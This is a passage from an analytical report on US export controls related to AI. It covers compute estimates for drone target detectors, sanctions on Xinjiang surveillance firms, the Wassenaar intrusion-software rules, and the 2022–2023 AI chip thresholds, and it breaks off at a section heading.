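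### Extensions and the Wassenaar proposal

An entry in the holding category lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. Otherwise the item moves to a permanent entry or becomes EAR99, which usually needs no licence. The time limit reflects the fact that buyers can get similar software elsewhere if only one country restricts it.

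The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. But the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS therefore extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time until January 6, 2023 (*Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022).

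To keep the entry after that date, the under secretary in charge of BIS had to determine that an extension served national security or foreign policy, and BIS had to publish the decision. Otherwise, the software would become EAR99. It is uncertain whether BIS extended the entry again, replaced it or let it lapse. In its first three years, the control did not gain the international support it was meant to have.

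### How much computing a detector needs

The computing needed to train such a detector can be estimated from four numbers:

training compute = operations per image × 3 × number of images × number of passes

The first number is the forward computation, the work needed to process one image. It is multiplied by 3 because calculating how to adjust the network after each image takes about twice as much work as processing it. A pass is one run through all the training images.

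Take a small detector that needs 1.6 × 10^10 operations per image, roughly the figure for the smaller versions of YOLO, a popular family of open-source detectors. Assume 100,000 images and 200 passes:

1.6 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^5 × 200 = 9.6 × 10^17, or about 10^18 operations

The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 was 10^26 operations, a hundred million times the estimate of about 10^18. One high-end AI chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would complete the training in about 40 minutes. The assumptions could be badly wrong and the total would still be far below the threshold. With a network ten times as demanding, ten times as many images and ten times as many passes, it would be about 10^21. A specialised detector may also need far fewer images, and with 1,000 the estimate falls to about 10^16.

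Running the detector also takes little computing power. At 30 images per second it needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, or 0.05 per cent of the peak speed of that high-end chip, so it doesn't need a data-centre processor. This supports the signatories' expectation that such weapons would be cheap, at least in computing costs, and means the detector uses too little compute for a compute threshold to be of much use.

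### Drones in Ukraine and a dataset of warships

The best current evidence on the hardware comes from Ukraine. Gupta and Reddie report that the small models its army runs have millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and are about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer sold for robots and other machines. Because a single American company designs Orins, the US government could in principle restrict them. But they are ordinary commercial products with many civilian buyers, and a small detector needs so little speed that other chips could replace them.

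These drones are not necessarily autonomous weapons in the sense of the 2015 letter. In many of them, a pilot picks the target and the software keeps the drone on course for the last part of the flight. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried. Evidence about small models and cheap chips therefore shows that recognition is easy to build, but not how often armies let software choose the target.

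Electronic warfare gives armies a reason to let drones attack without human approval. A drone that waits for approval needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, while one that recognises its target can carry on after the link fails. An army that requires human approval may therefore lose more drones than one that does not, which makes it harder for governments to agree on a rule and to keep to it in a war.

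Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin. Its name is the Chinese term for Aegis, the combat system on many American destroyers. According to Gupta and Reddie, its makers created it to train a detector that finds radar and missile components on destroyers of the US Navy and its allies. Such a detector could guide a missile to a specific part of a ship. The dataset alone doesn't prove that the Chinese navy has such a missile, or that any armed force has used the images.

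The American software control, 0D521, would have done little to stop a Chinese developer from training a detector on Zhousidun. It covered certain American training tools but not labelled images, and the developer could use free software. The developer most needed pictures of the ships and someone who knew which parts to mark.

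## Surveillance: blacklisted companies and controls on spying tools

The same neural network can be trained to find missile launchers in satellite pictures or faces in a crowd. By 2019 US officials were concerned about how police in Xinjiang, a region in western China, were using such software. The same camera can be used to watch a car park for thieves or a mosque for worshippers. Because the harm depended on the operator, the US government restricted sales to users it named. Governments also tried to control spying tools by defining the products themselves, which proved much harder.

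### The Xinjiang listings

On October 9, 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Twenty were police bodies: the Public Security Bureau of Xinjiang's regional government, 18 bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition developer iFlytek.

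BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) states that these organisations were listed for their part in repressing Xinjiang's Muslim minorities, mainly Uighurs and Kazakhs, through mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance". Officials accused the police of acting against US foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling those acts, but did not specify what each company had done.

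Under the listing, exporters needed a licence to send these organisations any item covered by BIS's regulations, including ordinary office software as well as surveillance equipment, and could use none of the usual exceptions. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to nearly all items, but would review applications case by case for a short list that included equipment for detecting explosives and protecting people from chemical or biological agents. This was stricter than in 2015, when officials reviewed all applications to supply the supercomputing centres case by case.

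Exporters only had to check a name against the list, so officials did not have to measure anything. But officials still had to find the right names and keep the list current. The committee that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

### Chips, money and customers after 2019

According to an Associated Press investigation printed in The Denver Gazette, the American chip companies Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, including in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the sanctions came. The Associated Press dates the end of their partnerships with the top two to 2019. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime within days of the sanctions, WorldECR (2019) reported.

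Companies that BIS had not blacklisted could keep buying. In 2022 Nvidia posted on Chinese social media that two other surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia told the Associated Press that those relationships had ended and that it does not work with police in China, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Listed companies also had ways around the restriction. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting time on Nvidia chips and that SenseTime was buying restricted parts through subsidiaries that were not on the list. MeriTalk reported that after BIS suspended its rule on affiliates in November 2025, a group of senators objected that listed companies could use subsidiaries and shell companies to avoid the restriction.

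The Entity List restricts what a company can buy but not how it raises money or sells its products, which the United States restricted through other rules. In December 2021 the Treasury Department barred Americans from investing in SenseTime as it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Megvii withdrew its application for a Shanghai listing in 2024. Congress stopped federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving the two companies' new models for sale in the United States.

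Despite the listing, Hikvision's revenue rose about 60 per cent, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the restrictions, and worldwide revenue is a poor guide to what police in Xinjiang can do.

### American chips in Urumqi

The best-documented use of American processors was at the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, in Xinjiang's capital. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that its computers could process more footage in a day than a person could watch in a year, and were used to look for faces and patterns of behaviour, track cars and monitor phones. The centre had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016. The Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon built it, according to a letter to Nvidia from the chairs of the CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China.

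The chips were high-end data-centre processors of their time. TOP500's *Xinjiang SC Center* lists two Sugon machines there. The 2018 machine combined Intel Xeon E5 processors with Nvidia's Tesla P100, and the 2019 machine used Xeon Gold processors with the newer Tesla V100. Researchers used the same Nvidia chips to train AI models. Mass surveillance did not require a record-breaking computer, since the faster machine had a theoretical peak of 3.9 petaflops, about a fourteenth of Tianhe-2's, and the site ranked no higher than 135th in the world.

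Surveillance in Xinjiang didn't require chips as fast as those BIS later restricted, either. BIS's first broad AI chip controls, written in 2022 partly on the ground of surveillance, set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The V100, which helped to watch Xinjiang, performs up to about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 125 × 16 = 2,000, less than half the limit.

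Sugon had been on the Entity List since June 2019 over military and nuclear simulation when the Times report appeared. The listing, written to address a military threat, therefore also cut off a supplier of surveillance technology, but too late to affect the chips already running in Urumqi.

Intel said that it no longer sold Sugon advanced chips for supercomputers and had not known that Sugon would misuse them, according to CRN's *U.S. Lawmakers Query Intel, Nvidia On Chips Used By China Against Uighurs*. If Intel did not know, a control that depended on its knowledge of the end use would not have stopped the sales.

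IPVM, a research company that covers video surveillance, found procurement documents for at least eight Chinese police projects that required chips from the American companies Nvidia and Intel for software meant to detect Uighurs. Campaign for Uyghurs' *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports the finding. The documents don't show whether police received the chips, but they fit the judgment of Brookings (2020) that China then had no viable replacement for Western chips and storage. For at least a few years, chips were a chokepoint for this kind of surveillance.

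More recent reports of chips in Xinjiang say less about surveillance. The Decoder summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that were to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. One developer planned to lease its servers to a company that sells general computing power.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries tried to control spying tools themselves, because they were worried about governments that bought spyware and used it against dissidents. In 2011 protesters who entered the offices of an Egyptian security agency found an offer for FinFisher, a European spyware product. In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified the same product in emails sent to Bahraini activists.

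The new control rested on a definition with two parts. "Intrusion software" is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- change the normal path by which a program runs, so that the device carries out instructions from outside

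The drafters restricted the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as a spyware operator's console. They also restricted the technology (in export law, the technical knowledge) needed to develop intrusion software. They did not restrict intrusion software itself, such as the program on a victim's phone, because anyone travelling with an infected laptop might then have needed a licence.

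The definition caused trouble because defenders break into computers as well. Suppose a researcher finds that a document reader mishandles files with very long titles. The maker may doubt that the flaw is serious, so the researcher writes a file that gets past the program's protections and makes it open the calculator. The file meets both parts of the definition, because it defeats a protection and makes the computer follow outside instructions. A spy could use the same file after replacing the command that opens the calculator with one that copies messages. Companies also pay penetration testers to attack their networks, and these testers use consoles that work much like those spies use.

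### The American draft of 2015

BIS published its draft version in May 2015, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS said the control included penetration-testing products. Officials also planned, as a general policy, to refuse licences for products that used flaws unknown to the software's maker.

More than 260 comments came in, most of them critical. The control on technical knowledge caused particular alarm because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw can count as an export when someone emails it abroad, or even shares it with a foreign colleague in an American office. Google said it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences to discuss flaws with its own engineers and with other companies.

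The draft also gave researchers an incentive to publish flaws rather than report them privately. An American who found a flaw in a German product might have needed a licence to tell the manufacturer privately, but not to post the details where criminals could read them, because the export regulations do not cover published information.

Supporters of the control blamed the American draft more than the Wassenaar text, which EU countries had applied since the end of 2014 without comparable opposition. This argument has some merit, since BIS had left out most of the usual licence exceptions. But Japan's version of the rules also caused problems. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws in phones, because of legal uncertainty about those rules.

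Events in Italy suggest that officials needed to know who was buying a spying tool. In July 2015 hackers published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, including a customer list with several repressive governments on it. Italy had given the company a broad licence to export its product, and withdrew the licence in 2016, when the product was much the same but its buyers were publicly known.

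### The redrafted text and the 2021 rule

BIS never finalized its draft rule. The US government went back to the Wassenaar group to renegotiate, won few changes in 2016 and reached agreement in December 2017. The countries narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted ordinary software updates. Most importantly, they exempted technical knowledge exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it.

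These last exemptions depend on conduct. An engineer needs no licence to send a working attack to the maker of the software it targets, but may need one to send the same code to a broker who supplies a secret police force. A rule based only on a description of the code could not distinguish the two cases.

The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. BIS kept a licence requirement on the items for every country except Canada, and then removed most of it through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Whether an exporter can use the exception depends on the answers to a few questions:

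- **Which country?** The exception does not cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.
- **Is the buyer a government?** In a longer list of countries that includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, sales to government users generally need a licence.
- **Who is the private buyer?** In some of those countries, China and Russia among them, most private buyers need one too, though banks, hospitals and people fixing a flaw can qualify for the exception.
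- **What is the tool for?** The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

The Wassenaar countries had based their control on a description of the product, but the American rule, eight years later, depended mostly on who the customer was. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing the rule, BIS went further and put two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List. NSO had been selling its Pegasus spyware with export licences from the Israeli government. Requiring a licence for such tools does little to protect dissidents abroad when the government that grants the licences approves of the sales.

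The item control still had some value. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. When a product requires a licence, prosecutors have a fairly simple point to prove, that the seller didn't have one, even if the requirement doesn't separate good buyers from bad ones.

### The European Union's rule on unlisted tools

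The EU revised its export law in 2021 partly to cover surveillance tools that are not on any control list. Regulation 2021/821, in force since September of that year, defines cyber-surveillance items as goods and software specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item of this type if the authorities notify it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

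The exporter must also tell the authorities if its checks on a sale show that the buyer intends such a use, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The weak point is that this duty begins only once the exporter is aware of the intended use, which depends on how hard it looks. National authorities may set a stricter standard under which suspicion is enough. The EU later banned some uses of biometric identification within its own borders, but the export rule leaves each sale to the judgment of the exporter and a national licensing office.

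### The 2024 proposal on facial recognition

The United States considered a similar move. In 2020 BIS asked the public about controls on surveillance technology. Eleven of the 22 comments it received favoured controls on uses and users over a longer list of products (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Exporters argued that the products are widespread and change quickly, and carmakers were already developing face recognition to unlock doors. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer rules that affect only a few customers, but the intrusion-software dispute had shown that the argument was sound.

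In July 2024 BIS, which had by then listed 103 organisations on human-rights grounds, proposed to do both. A new end-user control would have required a licence for anything on the Commerce Control List that an exporter knew was going to a "foreign-security end user" in certain countries. The term covered any body with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, as well as contractors, forensic laboratories, prisons and labour camps. The countries were those under a US arms embargo (such as China and Russia), those under a full embargo, and state sponsors of terrorism. Americans would also have needed a licence to support any such user that BIS had specifically marked on the Entity List.

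The item control would have added facial recognition systems to 3A981, an entry that already covers polygraphs and fingerprint analysers. BIS said it was targeting systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the proposed entry did not use those words. It covered facial recognition systems in general, except those that only detect a person or check someone's right to enter a building or use a device.

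That exclusion, too, depends mostly on how the technology is used. A typical program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to another. The same neural network can run in a phone, which compares its user's face with one stored list, and in a police system, which compares a passer-by's face with millions. BIS itself saw "no longer any effective difference" between systems that need a person's cooperation and those that work secretly.

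The proposal has stalled. The Commerce Department's autumn 2024 agenda listed it at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The highlights of the next agenda in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) omitted it but still included a companion proposal on military and intelligence users. A 2026 agenda, as summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also lists the companion but not the original proposal. The same agenda moves a planned control on equipment for monitoring telephone and data networks to the long-term actions, meaning the department does not expect to act on it within a year.

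On August 25, 2026, six members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary to complete the controls on surveillance tools. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), they complain that American companies can still legally sell facial recognition systems to security agencies in countries of concern for domestic surveillance. Sales to organisations on the Entity List, such as the Xinjiang police, remain off limits. The lawmakers want the item control to cover other ways of identifying people, such as by gait and heartbeat, and software that sorts people by race, sex or ethnicity.

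They also want to shift the burden of establishing who the users are onto the surveillance companies. Wyden had objected in 2024 that a sale to a private surveillance company would need no licence if the company kept its client list secret, as spyware firms generally do, CyberScoop reported. Under the letter's plan, foreign surveillance companies would face the restrictions unless they swore to their American suppliers that they had no intelligence or security clients outside a list of trusted countries. A company could still lie, but keeping its client list secret would no longer exempt it.

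## The 2022 and 2023 chip controls: one hardware threshold for several threats

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released its first broad controls on AI chips. Its earlier restrictions had applied to named buyers, such as the supercomputing centres it listed in 2015 and the surveillance companies it listed in 2019. The new rule required exporters to get a licence to send a sufficiently fast chip to anyone in China, whether a weapons laboratory or a hospital, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. BIS cited three threats to justify the rule but set a single limit on chips for all of them. A year later it rewrote the limit and added large AI models to the dangers it described.

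### What BIS feared in 2022

The attacker was the Chinese state, and BIS wanted to limit its use of advanced computing for three purposes:

- military decisions, planning and logistics, along with autonomous systems for radar, jamming, electronic warfare and intercepting signals
- "calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles
- surveillance, meaning AI tools that monitor and track citizens

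These jobs need very different computers. Simulating an explosion takes one enormous calculation with high-precision numbers. A police camera network does many small, mostly independent calculations, and a jammer's computer has to fit in a vehicle or an aircraft.

BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List. They included the National University of Defense Technology, listed over nuclear simulation, and SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua, listed over Xinjiang. Exporters now needed a licence to send them many chips made outside the United States with American technology. BIS explained that factories abroad produced many supercomputer parts, so ordinary export controls would miss them.

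### How three threats came to share a limit

By 2022, the argument for controlling AI through chips was about two years old. Ben Buchanan, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020) that machine-learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Of these three inputs, computing power is the easiest for a government to withhold, because it depends on physical chips. CSET's *AI Chips* added that specialised chips are essential for developing and using AI at scale. If so, limiting chips restrains every large-scale use of AI at once, and officials don't have to know which use a buyer has in mind.

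Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021, as did CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. The idea could have reached the people who wrote the rule through them, but their appointments don't show that it was decisive. ChinaTalk's late-2025 interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, summarises his later, fairly modest view as "compute leadership buys the U.S. time, not safety".

BIS said it applied the controls to the whole country because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its armed forces and its civilian companies and laboratories. Many existing controls on military uses applied only if the exporter knew about the use. BIS argued that fusion weakened those controls by making military uses harder to recognise.

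CSET had published evidence for this four months earlier in *Silicon Twist*, which examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. According to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, about 21,000 of these records concerned equipment, a keyword search left 323, and 24 of those explicitly mentioned AI chips. The 24 contracts covered 97 identifiable chips, nearly all designed by American companies. None of the seven suppliers was on an American restricted list, and one appeared to be an official Nvidia distributor. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed a licence.

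The study is good evidence that lists of names missed the Chinese army's suppliers. It is much weaker evidence of how much computing the army used, because 97 chips fill only about a dozen servers, the researchers couldn't confirm that the chips had arrived, and the military awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts in the same period. CSET recommended working with allies to control chips based on their technical features, and warned that a chip embargo on China would alienate partners and damage the American industry. BIS adopted a technical limit, but did so without allies.

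Military-civil fusion gives officials no basis for setting such a limit. If any Chinese company might pass its purchases to the army, no sale to China is safe, not even of laptops. On September 16, three weeks before the rule, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had given a better indication of where to set the limit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to think it enough to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also described export controls as a potential "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, citing the restrictions on Russia as the example.

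This aim reverses the logic of the older limit on computers, which BIS had raised repeatedly as ordinary machines became faster. If the limit stays fixed while American chips improve, the gap between what American and Chinese buyers can get grows every year. In 2023 BIS told a commenter that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described, and denied that they were meant to protect American industry from competition. An official who wants the largest possible lead doesn't need a separate threat model for jammers, warheads and cameras, so BIS may have named the three threats to justify a limit it had chosen on other grounds. The details of the limit give some support to this reading.

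### The 2022 test and the A100

Under the new entry on the control list, 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with puts chips that use different lengths on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The test therefore counts operations on the short numbers used in AI, which Adjusted Peak Performance does not.

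Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was then the most widely used chip for training large models. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, which is the second limit, and the chip exceeded the first limit by 4 per cent. This suggests that officials started from the A100 and set the limits just low enough to cover it. BIS had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China.

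The condition on links is also a clue to the jobs officials had in mind. Fast links matter when thousands of chips work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results, as in training a large model or simulating an explosion. A surveillance centre hardly needs fast links, because it can send each video to a different chip. The test BIS wrote fits the training of large models well, although its 2022 statement of the threat mentioned AI mostly as a way of processing data and did not discuss such training.

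### The supercomputer control

The 2022 rule also included an end-use control for very large machines. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Exporters needed a licence for many chips and computers, including ones slower than the new limit, if they knew the goods would go into such a machine in China. About 5,100 A100s reach 100 petaflops in the chip's fastest 64-bit mode, so the definition can cover a large AI cluster as well as a machine for weapons research. Tianhe-2, the computer at the centre of the 2015 dispute, was too slow at 54 petaflops, but the enlarged version that Washington blocked would have met the speed condition at 110.

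This control had the usual weakness of controls on use. One commenter pointed out that an exporter might sell to a site below 100 petaflops whose operator later added chips from elsewhere. BIS replied that exporters should evaluate what they learned in the normal course of business but need not collect a statement from every computer user in China. The limit on individual chips was going to affect far more trade. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new chip and computer entries, and five from the section of the regulations that contained the supercomputer control.

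### The A800

In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced a chip for China called the A800. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Because the A800 didn't meet the second condition for control, 3A090 didn't require Nvidia to get a licence to sell it. BIS had covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster link, so Nvidia had to make sure buyers couldn't restore the full speed with software.

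The A800's slower link was only a small disadvantage to buyers. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours on a group of A100s, which spend 80 hours calculating and 20 hours waiting for data from other chips. On A800s the waiting would take one and a half times as long, or 30 hours, so the run would take 110 hours. A developer could make up for the delay with 10 per cent more chips.

In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the much faster H100. The H800 had the slower link but kept the H100's 16-bit speed, about three times that of the A100. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that was much faster for most AI work than the A100, which they could not buy. The second condition was meant to limit the rule to chips for very large jobs, but in practice it gave Nvidia a simple way to keep selling such chips.

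### The 2023 repair

BIS released a revised rule on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the condition on links from 3A090, although it told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping it. The new version uses two quantities:

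total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only dies that do calculations and have modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.

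For the A100 the result is the same number as before. It performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures 826 square millimetres:

- TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

A chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The 4,800 and 5.92 limits are both just below the A100's figures.

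BIS added performance density because a buyer might otherwise combine many smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer divides the A100's design into three. Each third has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its die is also a third of the size, about 275 square millimetres, so its density is still 6.04 and it needs a licence. Quarters would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the test, but a buyer would need many more chips and connections to do the same work.

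BIS also set a lower tier for chips that it thought "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large systems. This tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters can send data-centre chips in this tier to China without a licence if they notify BIS first and officials don't object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and need only the notification above it.

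These are the results for five Nvidia chips, calculated from the manufacturer's figures:

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 300 | 2.5 | no | no |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |

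The rewritten test closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, but only after about a year of such sales. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits. The test also caught products that were not mainly AI chips. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found three general-purpose processors from Tachyum that might need a full licence, "whether BIS intended this or not", and 13 Intel Xeon processors that seemed to fall under the notification procedure.

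BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through them. Officials would normally approve applications for most of those countries. The requirement also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, since some had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS recognised that a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips, but for the time being it only asked for comments on how to address this.

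### Large models in the stated threat

In 2023 BIS repeated its concerns about weapons and surveillance, but it now worried that the harm could come through "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses.) BIS argued that such models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and make military planning faster and more accurate. It also listed uses in war for the most capable models, including cyberattacks, unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons.

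The 2022 rule was meant to keep China's army and police from using fast chips directly. By the 2023 revision, the concern was that a civilian company could use the chips to train a model that the army then adopted. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had shown the public what large models could do. Thirteen days after the revised rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used almost the same term as the rule for the models it covered.

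BIS kept the main threshold at 4,800. It had introduced that number to counter jammers, warheads and cameras, and now used it against large models too. BIS gave surveillance much less attention than before. It mentioned the subject in the introduction and in replies to comments, where it cited the 2019 listings over Xinjiang, but the reasons it gave for expanding the controls were mostly military.

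### Recognition and surveillance

The chip limit does little to restrict small recognition models, because training one without a fast chip takes only a few hours longer. An Nvidia V100 at 40 per cent of its top speed performs 5 × 10^13 operations per second, enough to run a small detector on about 100 cameras.

Police in Urumqi used V100s, which need no licence under either version of 3A090. The Entity List covers surveillance better because it also applies to slower chips. However, surveillance companies that aren't on the list can buy V100s freely. The 3A090 threshold matters more for newer systems that describe whole scenes or search video in response to a written question, because they use larger models.

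Automatic target recognition is probably the weakest example on BIS's 2023 list, for the same reason. One commenter argued that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, on which American controls have little effect. BIS conceded that certain weapons "may not rely on the most advanced ICs" (chips), but maintained that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

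### Weapons calculations

Physicists who simulate warheads work mostly with 64-bit numbers, for which the chip limit is rather high. A chip has to perform 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second to reach the limit of 4,800, and the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion. A scientific chip that performed 40 trillion, and scored no higher at the lower precisions used for AI, would have scored 2,560 and needed no licence under the 2022 version of 3A090, but 2,500 of them would make a 100-petaflop machine. The supercomputer control and the listings of the centres themselves address this threat more directly.

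Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100, but left the 16-bit speed unchanged. This made the H800 poor for simulating warheads but excellent for training AI models. For about a year, it was legal to sell in China without a licence under 3A090.

How much a weapons programme needs such speed is debatable. The United States developed the basic designs of the warheads it still deploys before its last nuclear test in 1992, when no computer in the world reached one teraflop. More computing helps a country that wants to change its designs without testing them. There is at least demand for it in China, where units that work on simulating nuclear explosions were among those that tried to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times report, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips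 even post Washington export controls*.

### What the Chinese military asks for

The Times based its report on the largest published collection of such purchases. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 procurement records from China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and government, dated 2019 to 2025. It traced the trade through 374 companies and organisations, some of them shell companies. More than 540 of the records named a particular chip (WireScreen, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), and nearly half of those were for the A100 or A800 (The Wire China, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*).

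Other records show small purchases by universities. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The buyers often hid the chips in large orders for many different products. The Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the 28 organisations whose restrictions BIS had tightened in 2022, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to a Reuters investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers with sanctioned Nvidia AI chips*.

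These numbers are tiny next to what a large model requires, which is part of the difficulty. A smuggler can hide eight chips among ordinary office equipment, and eight are enough for many military jobs. Some of those jobs don't involve AI. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100s to run hashcat, a free password-cracking program that also works on gaming cards.

Some buyers would have accepted chips that BIS did not restrict. In July 2024 a military unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick cite this request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* as evidence of demand for controlled hardware. It is equally good evidence that the V100, an unrestricted chip with a TPP of 2,000, was fast enough for that buyer.

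Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. The hundreds of requests are evidence against this, but CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell from public documents how many such chips the military uses. Many of the documents they reviewed require Chinese technology.

### Civilian models in military use

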